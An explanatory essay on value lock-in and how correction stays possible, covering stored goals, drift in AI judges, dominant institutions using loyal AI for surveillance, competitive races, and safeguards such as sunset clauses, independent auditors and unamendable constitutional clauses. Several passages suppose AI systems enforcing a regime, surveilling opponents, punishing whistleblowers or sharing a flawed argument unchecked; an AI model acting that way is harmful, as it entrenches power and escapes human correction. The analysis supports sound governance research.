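Writing preserves only part of what the writer thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with an institution's founders could answer new questions on their behalf. So could a working software copy of a founder's brain, if anyone learns to make one. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution.

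A mind in software is a long string of digits, which a computer can copy exactly and check for damage. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of going wrong before the next check, when the computer resets every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies go wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to go wrong, and the chance falls to about 0.001%.

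These figures assume the copies fail independently. In the last column of this table, a single copy still fails 1% of the time, but in a tenth of those cases a shared cause makes all the copies fail together.

| Copies | Majority wrong, if failures are independent | Majority wrong, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% |

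More copies protect against stray radiation and worn-out parts, but not against failures the copies share. The town had the same problem when all ten of the checkers it hired used the factory's figures.

Readers discussing the Forethought essay online asked how much storage it would take to preserve data for a billion years. A co-author calculated this for a petabyte (a million billion bytes), using a published error rate for ordinary computer memory and assuming that errors are corrected once a day by majority vote among the copies. An unprotected bit would have a 0.4% chance of surviving. With three copies of every bit, the petabyte would still accumulate at least a million errors, but with five it would have a 99.99% chance of containing none. Keeping all five copies at each of five sites would protect the data against fires and earthquakes, provided someone noticed and replaced a lost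 set within a day. This would take 25 times the original storage, which is affordable if only a few crucial files need it.

The calculation assumes that a working civilisation supplies electricity and replaces old hardware throughout. Voting can't recover data from a disk that has lost its magnetism. So the record, which was meant to make the institution last, would itself last only as long as an institution maintained it.

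Error correction also preserves mistakes in the original. If the founders told the system to maximise national income and forgot to mention the welfare of the country's people, every copy would have the same omission, so comparing copies would not reveal it.

### How a perfectly stored goal can still shift

Suppose an AI judge has the goal of protecting democracy. Two hundred years later, it must decide whether each software copy of a person gets a vote. Its stored goal has not changed, but its answer may depend on what it has learnt since. After decades of negotiating with politicians, it might interpret democracy differently than a fresh copy of itself would.

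This would matter less if an AI system stored its goals separately from its knowledge. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits, intuitions and experience, and a new experience can change them. Finnveden and colleagues think that if AGI turns out to be similar, it would be hard to be confident that learning never altered its goals.

One suggested remedy is for the institution to regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested version, which would leave little time for their goals to change. But an AI judge reset to a version from two centuries ago would know nothing about software people, so somebody would have to brief it. Whoever wrote the briefing could influence the verdict, since leaving out a few facts can easily make a good decision sound terrible.

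The institution could therefore brief several copies of the judge differently, give each the arguments in a different order, and let them compare conclusions. A majority vote would remove random differences. Less experienced copies could also question the more experienced ones and report any that had begun to doubt the founding principles.

These cross-checks have the same weakness as the stored digits, because copies of one mind may all make the same mistake. One reader gave the example of a civilisation devoted to maximising happiness. An AI system there finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce happiness twice as efficiently. The argument is wrong, but all the AI systems share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing, so they all approve the design and the civilisation starts to produce something other than happiness.

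The author who replied broadly agreed that this could happen. He thought a competent civilisation would probably avoid it by repeating its reasoning under many conditions and staying open to criticism, but he was more pessimistic about one attached to its current views. The problem is therefore worst for a regime whose whole aim is to stay as it is.

A regime like that could try the third remedy and stop asking difficult questions. It could give most AI systems narrow jobs, forbid philosophy, and even halt new technology so that no unfamiliar dilemmas arose. The author called the narrow-jobs policy "unreasonably conservative" and thought it seemed a bad idea, though possible. The reader doubted that anyone could design a filter to catch every harmful argument, and pointed out that new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely. Halting technology too early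 would also trap the institution on Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years.

Further thought might instead lead institutions with very different starting points to similar conclusions, for example if there are moral truths to discover. Finnveden and colleagues concede that, in that case, their claim about stabilising many different value systems would be false for institutions that kept thinking. The claim would still hold for institutions that refused to think further. Moral convergence would therefore offer the least protection against a regime that bans moral inquiry.

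Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality produces stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, yet people keep rewriting it, and old programs tend to stop working well as the systems around them change. These examples refute any argument that relies on immortality alone. They are weaker evidence against Finnveden and colleagues, because no firm or city has been able to restart its founders' minds or test thousands of copies of its staff. But they suggest that an institution that refuses to change will often become less competent.

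Drift also wouldn't necessarily help the people living under the institution. Unlike a correction, it results from errors, which may not change the goal for the better. For example, a regime that exists to glorify its founder could gradually come to glorify his successor instead, without improving anyone's life.

The paper calls the arguments about storing information and resisting outsiders "solid". It expresses less confidence about alignment and drift, though it finds no credible objection that rules out complete stability. It expresses the most confidence about a society lasting millions of years on Earth, since that is compatible with total stagnation. It estimates a better than even chance that a trillion-year society is feasible, but treats only a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust. All these judgements concern what someone with enough resources could build, so the chance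 that someone actually builds such a society must be lower.

### Holding power against everyone else

The argument about resisting outsiders concerns a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power that it aims to keep. If it could make unlimited loyal AI systems, it wouldn't need anyone else's work, so a strike wouldn't hurt it. Its opponents would have to attack it instead, and it could assign an AI system to watch each of them.

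Watching people around the clock with AI would have been expensive in 2022. Renting processors with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or somewhat more, cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Ten years at those rates would cut the annual bill to between $300 and $15,000, for the hardware alone. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need such constant surveillance, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army, or settling parts of space beyond its control.

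Natural disasters would threaten such an institution less than they threaten people today. Ord estimates the chance of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that rate continued for a million years, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding one. Much of the danger from asteroids and volcanoes comes from dust that would block sunlight and kill crops, but machines running on nuclear power wouldn't depend on either.

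The main uncertainty in the paper is about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage if one body controlled everything. Spreading copies of a system across the planet protects it from earthquakes, but an attacker who found a flaw in one copy could use it against all of them.

New technology could also force a dominant institution to choose between its goals. Suppose the institution aims to stay in power, obey the public, and leave people's beliefs alone. If an invention changes how people communicate and they decide they want a different government, the institution has to give up one of these goals. Perfect loyalty to the founders' instructions wouldn't settle which goal to give up, unless the founders had ranked them.

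Achieving dominance may be the harder part. Hanson thinks only one proposed scenario comes close to producing it, in which a single AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world combined, and he has long been sceptical of that scenario. Holden Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that a modest lead might be enough, because a country that used AI to automate scientific research a few months before others could gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress. They disagree mainly about how quickly AI would speed up research and how long others would take to copy the results, and neither can settle those questions from history.

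Hanson also expects any power that dominated Earth to meet rival alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so he says "forever just isn't at issue". Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end a lock-in. But a billion years is far too long to wait to correct a harmful regime.

### Loyal children and unshakeable beliefs

MacAskill describes how correction could be prevented with less force. For example, generational turnover would change little if older people could choose the values of the young. If most future minds are AI systems, someone will choose their preferences, and people may eventually be able to choose those of their biological children too. A dictator would not need to watch subjects who had been born or created to approve of him. Even in a democracy, if all parents chose to have children who shared the prevailing moral views, society could lose an important source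 of moral progress without anyone planning it.

Adults might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious believer could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would change his mind. Someone else could make himself want to obey a teacher and want to keep that desire, and the second preference would protect the first. People can correct a state that lasts because they consent to it, as long as they can change their minds and persuade others, but edits like these would take away both abilities.

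No one can do this to a human mind today. Developers already design AI systems, but they don't yet have the control over the systems' preferences that MacAskill imagines. Social pressure in a community that admired open-mindedness could also discourage irreversible edits as strongly as a sect encouraged them.

Defence could also gain a lasting advantage over attack. In the past, new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, but star systems might stay defensible because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances. If nobody could take a star system from its owner, the first distribution of them could become permanent, even without a single government ruling them all. If they were claimed on a first-come, first-served basis, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would keep nearly everything.

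MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects that last as long as civilisation does. He estimates, from personal judgement rather than a model, that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### Does lock-in need a ruler?

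A dominant institution has a goal that it can store and have guards protect. In the checking game, universal skipping isn't any organisation's goal, so none of them stores or guards it. It could end next year even if each organisation used AI that served it perfectly and kept its goals in 25 copies. In the first version of the game, every organisation would be glad to see it end.

AI could still make the trap last longer without anyone intending it. Human eccentricity is a way out of many bad arrangements, and automation could remove most of it. When each organisation has a one in ten chance of a stray check each year, such checks would free the ten organisations after an average of about 6,800 years. If more consistent AI managers reduced that chance to one in a thousand, the average wait would be about five million billion years.

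But AI could also make it much easier to leave a harmful equilibrium on purpose. The ten organisations' AI systems could agree on a date, confirm that everyone was ready, and switch together within seconds. In the second version of the game, where each organisation gains by defecting afterwards, they would also need an authority to keep punishing defectors. MacAskill explains how AI might supply one. Two countries could build their military and police systems to obey a treaty, and each could inspect the other's systems to check that it had done so. Neither could then break the treaty in secret or order its forces to ignore it. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that AI built to enforce a compromise could make promises credible.

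An enforced treaty of this kind would be a good way to solve a social dilemma, if engineers learn to interpret AI systems well enough to verify what they will do. It could also be used against people who had no part in negotiating it. The organisations might agree to hide their errors from the public and have their AI systems punish anyone who revealed them. The AI systems would then be protecting the harmful equilibrium from correction, even though no single organisation was in charge.

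Finnveden and colleagues think values might even stabilise without much effort from anyone if technology had stopped advancing, people no longer died of old age, anyone could cheaply build AI that kept to whatever goal it was given, and AI systems were equally good at gaining power whatever their ultimate goals. They call this combination "not very unlikely".

However, arrangements can change even if values don't. Swedish drivers could have kept the same preferences forever and still agreed to switch to the other side of the road. Fixed values would do more to preserve a social dilemma, since each participant would keep preferring 9 points to 7, but a treaty could still end it.

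The last of the four conditions, that all values compete equally well, also conflicts with one of the main accounts of harm that nobody chose. If that condition held, nobody would be under competitive pressure to abandon good values. Critch's automated companies are under that pressure, because a company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. Schaeffer's (2025) notes on a talk by Joe Carlsmith, in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, mention competitive disadvantages "imposed by values themselves", such as refusing to do certain things. A company with patient owners can postpone its spending on good causes until it has won, but it has to refuse to deceive customers while it is still competing. The argument that values stabilise by default and the argument that competition erodes them therefore probably apply to different worlds, and can't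 simply be added together.

### A race that nobody runs

Competition is the best candidate for what could make a harmful equilibrium permanent without a ruler. Karnofsky argues that technology could remove most of the things that have kept societies changing, but that rivalry between societies might survive. He describes a future of "predictable competitive dynamics", in which everyone can foresee the outcome although nobody chooses it. In that future, the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings take over most of the galaxy and do little except gather resources. He is far from confident about this line of thought.

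Carlsmith worries about the same thing in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). Even if developers solve alignment, values such as beauty and the prevention of suffering might lose to what he calls "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake.

A small difference in saving could eventually leave one group with almost all the capital. Suppose two groups each own half of the world's capital, which earns 10% a year. One group reinvests all its income. The other spends 1% of its income on art and leisure and reinvests the rest, so its capital grows by 9.9% a year. After 500 years the second group owns 39% of the total, and after about 5,000 years it owns 1%.

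If the free resources run out after 500 years, what happens next depends on whether anyone can take what others own. If defence is easy, the second group keeps its 39% and can spend all its income on art. If attack is easy, the larger group may take everything. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value, but thought serious countermeasures would be necessary if space did not favour defenders strongly enough.

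Nobody knows whether competition between AI systems would destroy good values. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk by Beren Millidge, discusses Scott Alexander's fear that AI systems that can copy themselves quickly would compete until everything but survival was gone. Millidge thinks a world with many competing AI systems is much less well understood than one ruled by a single system, and says "we kind of have no real clue" what a world with many would be like. Human evolution was also competitive, and it produced affection and fairness along with a good deal of cruelty.

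### Shocks and newcomers

An unguarded equilibrium can be ended by accidents that a dominant institution would work to prevent. An inventor may find a cheaper way to check reports, or a war may destroy the companies that depend on skipping those checks. Even rare shocks will end the equilibrium eventually unless the yearly chance of escape falls fast enough, and nobody has the job of reducing that chance. It might fall anyway if inventions became rarer and societies became better at surviving disasters, but it would have to fall for every way out at once.

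The argument that unguarded equilibria are fragile is strong for coordination traps but much weaker for races in which restraint is a disadvantage. Newcomers to a coordination trap can start a better practice and attract others if they bring enough partners. In a race, newcomers face the same pressure as everyone else, and a scrupulous one loses business to less scrupulous competitors. A shock that wipes out half the companies doesn't remove this pressure, so the rest keep racing.

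A race can still end in other ways. Karnofsky mentions that one competitor might win outright, the major powers might divide up space and promise not to attack one another, or defence might become so easy that fighting stops. In reply to a reader of the Forethought essay, one of its authors agreed that competition among many powers could prevent lock-in in practice. But he also saw a real chance that the powers would set up a stable compromise institution, or that each would make itself stable and their dealings would become predictable. Each of these outcomes would end the race but leave someone with the power to preserve what the race had produced.

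So someone could later start defending a harmful equilibrium that nobody chose. Finnveden and colleagues give a reason why this might happen early. If AI speeds up research and politics, people could live through decades of upheaval in a year. Leaders would then want much more stability to stay alive and in office, whatever they thought about the distant future. They would probably start by protecting the arrangements they already relied on. A government that depended on Critch's automated companies for food and electricity might forbid anyone to interfere with them, and use its own AI systems to enforce the ban. Reformers who could previously have ended the harm with a treaty or a better invention would then also have to persuade or defeat the government.

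## What would keep correction possible?

Once a country depends on automated companies for its food and electricity, every way out is painful. Keeping a way out costs less at the start, before employers have dismissed the people who could do the work, but nobody knows yet whether anyone will need it. Economists worked out how to weigh that cost while studying another irreversible decision, whether to build on wilderness.

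### What a way back is worth

If people preserve a valley this year, they can still dam it next year, but once they flood it they can't restore it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preservation therefore has extra value if people will learn more in the meantime about what the valley is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value, the value of being able to act on information that arrives later.

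Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city can hand its ambulance dispatching to an AI system. If the city dismisses its dispatchers at once, the savings pay for extra ambulances, which save 10 lives in the first five years. If it keeps enough dispatchers to take over again, it can afford fewer ambulances and saves 6 lives. In the following decade, a sound system will save 20 more lives, but there is a 30% chance that the system has a flaw that will emerge as the city grows and cause 30 deaths. Just before that decade begins, a study will reveal whether the system has the flaw.

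| | First five years | Next decade, if sound (70%) | Next decade, if flawed (30%) | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the dispatchers now | 10 | 20 | −30 | 15 |
| Keep them, then act on the study | 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Keep them, then dismiss them without a study | 6 | 20 | −30 | 11 |

The city saves the most lives on average by keeping the dispatchers, although it saves fewer at first. Being able to act on the study saves 9 lives on average (20 − 11), and keeping the dispatchers loses 4. Without a study, the city should dismiss them now, because waiting would lose 4 lives with no benefit.

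In the 70% of cases where the system turns out to be sound, those 4 people die for a precaution that nobody needed. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of a flaw is above 4/30, or about 13%. At 5%, dismissing the dispatchers saves 27.5 lives on average, and keeping them saves 25. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should always wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people must still compare with its costs.

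Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate change. Waiting for better science avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, which is also hard to reverse. The chapter also describes one of the few attempts to measure option value, a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica. In that study, option value justified preserving somewhat more forest, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

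Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil under the sea. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, though they think separate research can usually answer environmental questions. AI is probably a mixed case, because developers can test one model in a laboratory, but the experiments on teams of agents suggest that such tests don't reveal how a group will behave. A trial in one city, with the dispatchers still employed, would provide some of that information and leave other cities free to refuse.

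The city gains from waiting only if the study is reliable, somebody acts on its results, and the city can still dispatch ambulances another way. If the study detects a flaw only half the time, the advantage of waiting falls from 5 lives to 0.5.

### Arrangements that expire unless renewed

Harmful arrangements often survive because ending them takes effort. With an expiry clause, an arrangement ends unless somebody renews it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends such clauses for major new laws and institutions. He thinks they are especially useful for questions nobody can answer yet, such as what rights to give AI systems. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. He also suggests that if AI speeds up events, a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years.

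His example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

Since 1977, many Texas state agencies have been set to expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them after a review. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews and reports that the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 while moving or merging their work. Amendment is more common, and 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. These are the commission's own figures, and they don't show how many of the changes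 would have happened anyway.

A deadline gives leverage to anyone who can delay the renewal. Expiring agencies were the main reason for a special session of the Texas legislature in 2017, according to the Texas Comptroller's *The Texas Sunset Review Process*. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, complains that special interests use must-pass renewal bills to expand government.

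The US Congress let a surveillance law, Section 702, expire on 12 June 2026. The law allows US agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and they also collect many Americans' messages. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that each renewal had forced a long debate about privacy, as an expiry clause should. But the final obstacle to renewal this time was a dispute over President Trump's choice of an acting intelligence chief.

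The lapse also didn't require the agencies to stop. A court had already approved the programme for a year, and experts quoted in Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* expected collection to continue under that approval until March 2027. Companies that refused to hand over messages would still risk a fine of $250,000 a day, as WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) explains. An expiry date may therefore fail to stop a programme if the law contains exceptions.

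Expiry also threatens good laws. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, a good law has a 35% chance of surviving ten of them. This is a particular problem for rules that restrain the powerful. An industry that dislikes its regulator normally has to persuade a legislature to abolish it, but if the regulator's mandate expires every few years, the industry only has to block the renewal. Expiry dates therefore make more sense for powers than for the checks that limit them.

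### Auditors whom the firm can't choose

The town with the poisoned river needed a laboratory that didn't depend on the factory. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of how much this kind of independence achieves in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had submitted yearly audits by firms they hired and paid. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports and could keep a client for only three years in a row. Even so, they often charged less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings. When independent technicians measured again, they found that 29% of audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit.

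The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a new system. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random and received a flat fee from a central fund, which covered the work. Technicians made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives and not simply from better auditors.

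The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. A second technician could also measure the same pollutant at the same place a few weeks later. AI auditors lack that advantage, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model is safe, and testers often depend on the developer for access. Separate funding would therefore help much less without a legal right to run tests and a supply of experts who don't expect to work for the developer next. How well the audit laws of 2026 work will depend on such details.

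A central fund also creates a new target, since whoever controls it can put pressure on every auditor at once.

### More than one supplier

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of the total, by Microsoft's estimate. Many belonged to large organisations that other people relied on, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Computers with other security software kept working.

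Variety limits the damage one fault can do. It also gives people something to compare and to switch to, as the cheap flights within California did for critics of the US airline regulator. But AI systems from different companies may share faults. Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The mistakes of more accurate models tended to be more alike, even when different companies had built the models. So if the ambulance service bought a second model to check the first, the second would catch fewer errors than the service might expect.

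MacAskill wants armed forces to buy AI from several providers, which would make it harder for a few people to use every system in a coup. Nobody has tested this safeguard. It would fail if one cloud company hosted all the systems and could alter them, or if the providers had all trained their models on the output of the same earlier model. Using several providers also does little to slow a race, because they all face the same competition.

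### Practising without the machine

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations, operated the switches by hand, and restored it within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

Skills fade without practice, and drills can show which ones remain. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks usually left to automation, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A drill that tested only straight and level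 flight would have missed these problems.

The ambulance service could check whether its dispatchers were still competent by having them handle real calls without AI for a day every few months. It would learn more if these days were unannounced, since dispatchers could prepare for announced ones. But if the AI is better than the dispatchers, some callers will wait longer on those days, and someone may die. The service could reduce this risk by letting the dispatchers decide first and showing them the AI's answer a few seconds later, though this would be an easier test.

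Competition also makes it hard to keep a fallback. A company that pays people to stay in practice has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and it may see no benefit for decades. This is the social dilemma from the checking game, so a regulator would probably have to require every company to run drills.

### Making correction hard to remove

All these safeguards will have opponents, because someone can save money or gain power by removing them. A safeguard that a simple majority can abolish may be gone by the time people need it, but one that nobody can abolish is itself locked in. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's term for this problem, the "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

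One way to keep correction possible is to protect some principles from amendment, as Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has done since 1949. In March 1933, after the arrest of many opposition deputies, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act by more than the required two-thirds majority. The act let Hitler's government make laws on its own, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Basic Law's drafters wanted to stop a future parliament from voting away democracy in the same way. Two-thirds of both chambers can amend most of the Basic Law, but Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states.

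The clause mostly protects ways of making decisions and leaves the decisions open. A German majority can change taxes or leave an alliance, but it can't abolish elections. Even the clause may be escapable, because under Article 146 the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether that constitution could drop the protected principles.

In their Forethought essay, Finnveden and colleagues describe a more general version of this idea, in which an institution resists all change except through a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They think this could plausibly be good, but acknowledge that it might require some of the same procedures as locking in particular values. If engineers learned to build an AI system that protected elections for a thousand years, someone could use the same methods to protect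 a dynasty.

Somebody also has to choose and define the endorsed sources. If votes are one of them, someone must decide who gets a vote. If each software copy of a person had one, whoever owned the most computers could win every election. If moral reflection is one of them, someone must judge whether people who changed their minds after years of talking to a persuasive AI system were reflecting or had been manipulated. The founders could let later generations revise the list, but then a captured generation could revise it too, and if they forbid revision, their own mistakes will last as long as the institution does.

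One compromise is to make revision slow. Sweden's parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, which gives voters time to find out what the amendment would do. This works best if the two parliaments are likely to differ. Suppose 2% of parliaments would vote to abolish a vital check. If each parliament's views were independent of the last one's, the second vote would stop 98% of attempts. But if the party behind the attempt had an even chance of winning the next election, the second vote would stop only half. A slow procedure also delays good reforms.

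Even an unamendable clause needs someone to interpret it. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court interprets Article 79(3), which protects certain constitutional principles from amendment. In 1970 the court upheld an amendment that let the state tap some people's phones without telling them and let a body chosen by parliament review the tapping in place of the courts. Three of the eight judges dissented because they thought the amendment violated the protected principles. The other five decided how much Article 79(3) protected without any change to its wording.

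Someone who wants to defeat such a clause can therefore try to control the guardian. After Poland's 2015 parliamentary election, the new governing party filled three constitutional court seats that the previous parliament had already lawfully filled. In December 2024, partly with Poland in mind, German legislators moved the rules on their own court's size and its judges' twelve-year terms from an ordinary law into the constitution. They left out the rule that electing a judge takes a two-thirds majority, so a simple majority might still be able to change that rule. If the guardian were an AI, the people to watch would be those who train it, update it and give it new information.

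### The case against a guardian

Robin Hanson thinks central safeguards against lock-in could cause it. A body strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to hold off major changes while humanity reflects, would also be strong enough to impose its own values. Competition might eventually make values converge too, but he guesses this would happen much faster under a central power. He also suspects that many people who favour such a power want to lock in the values they already hold.

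MacAskill argues against leaving things alone because the ideologies with the greatest military power would then suppress the rest. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he also argues that if everyone knew that nobody could lock in their values, people would feel less pressure to be first and would take more care.

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill considers the danger from his own safeguards, after Hanson complained in 2022 that he had not. He warns that a single project to build superintelligent AI might grow into something like a world government, and he prefers plans that divide power among several companies or democratic countries. He expects Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, for example, to have bargaining power while AI is advancing quickly, because each has important parts of the chip industry.

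The danger a guardian poses depends on its powers. The German court can strike down a law, but it has no police force and can't pass laws. A determined government could defy it, and if the judges abused their position, officials could refuse to carry out their rulings. A guardian with AI systems to enforce its decisions would be much harder to defy, whether it was right or wrong. Hanson's warning therefore applies most strongly to a world body with its own AI forces, and less to courts, auditors and rival suppliers that can block an action or offer an alternative but can't give orders to everyone. However, bodies this limited may be unable to stop a race between great powers, and a safeguard strong enough to stop one would probably also be worth capturing.
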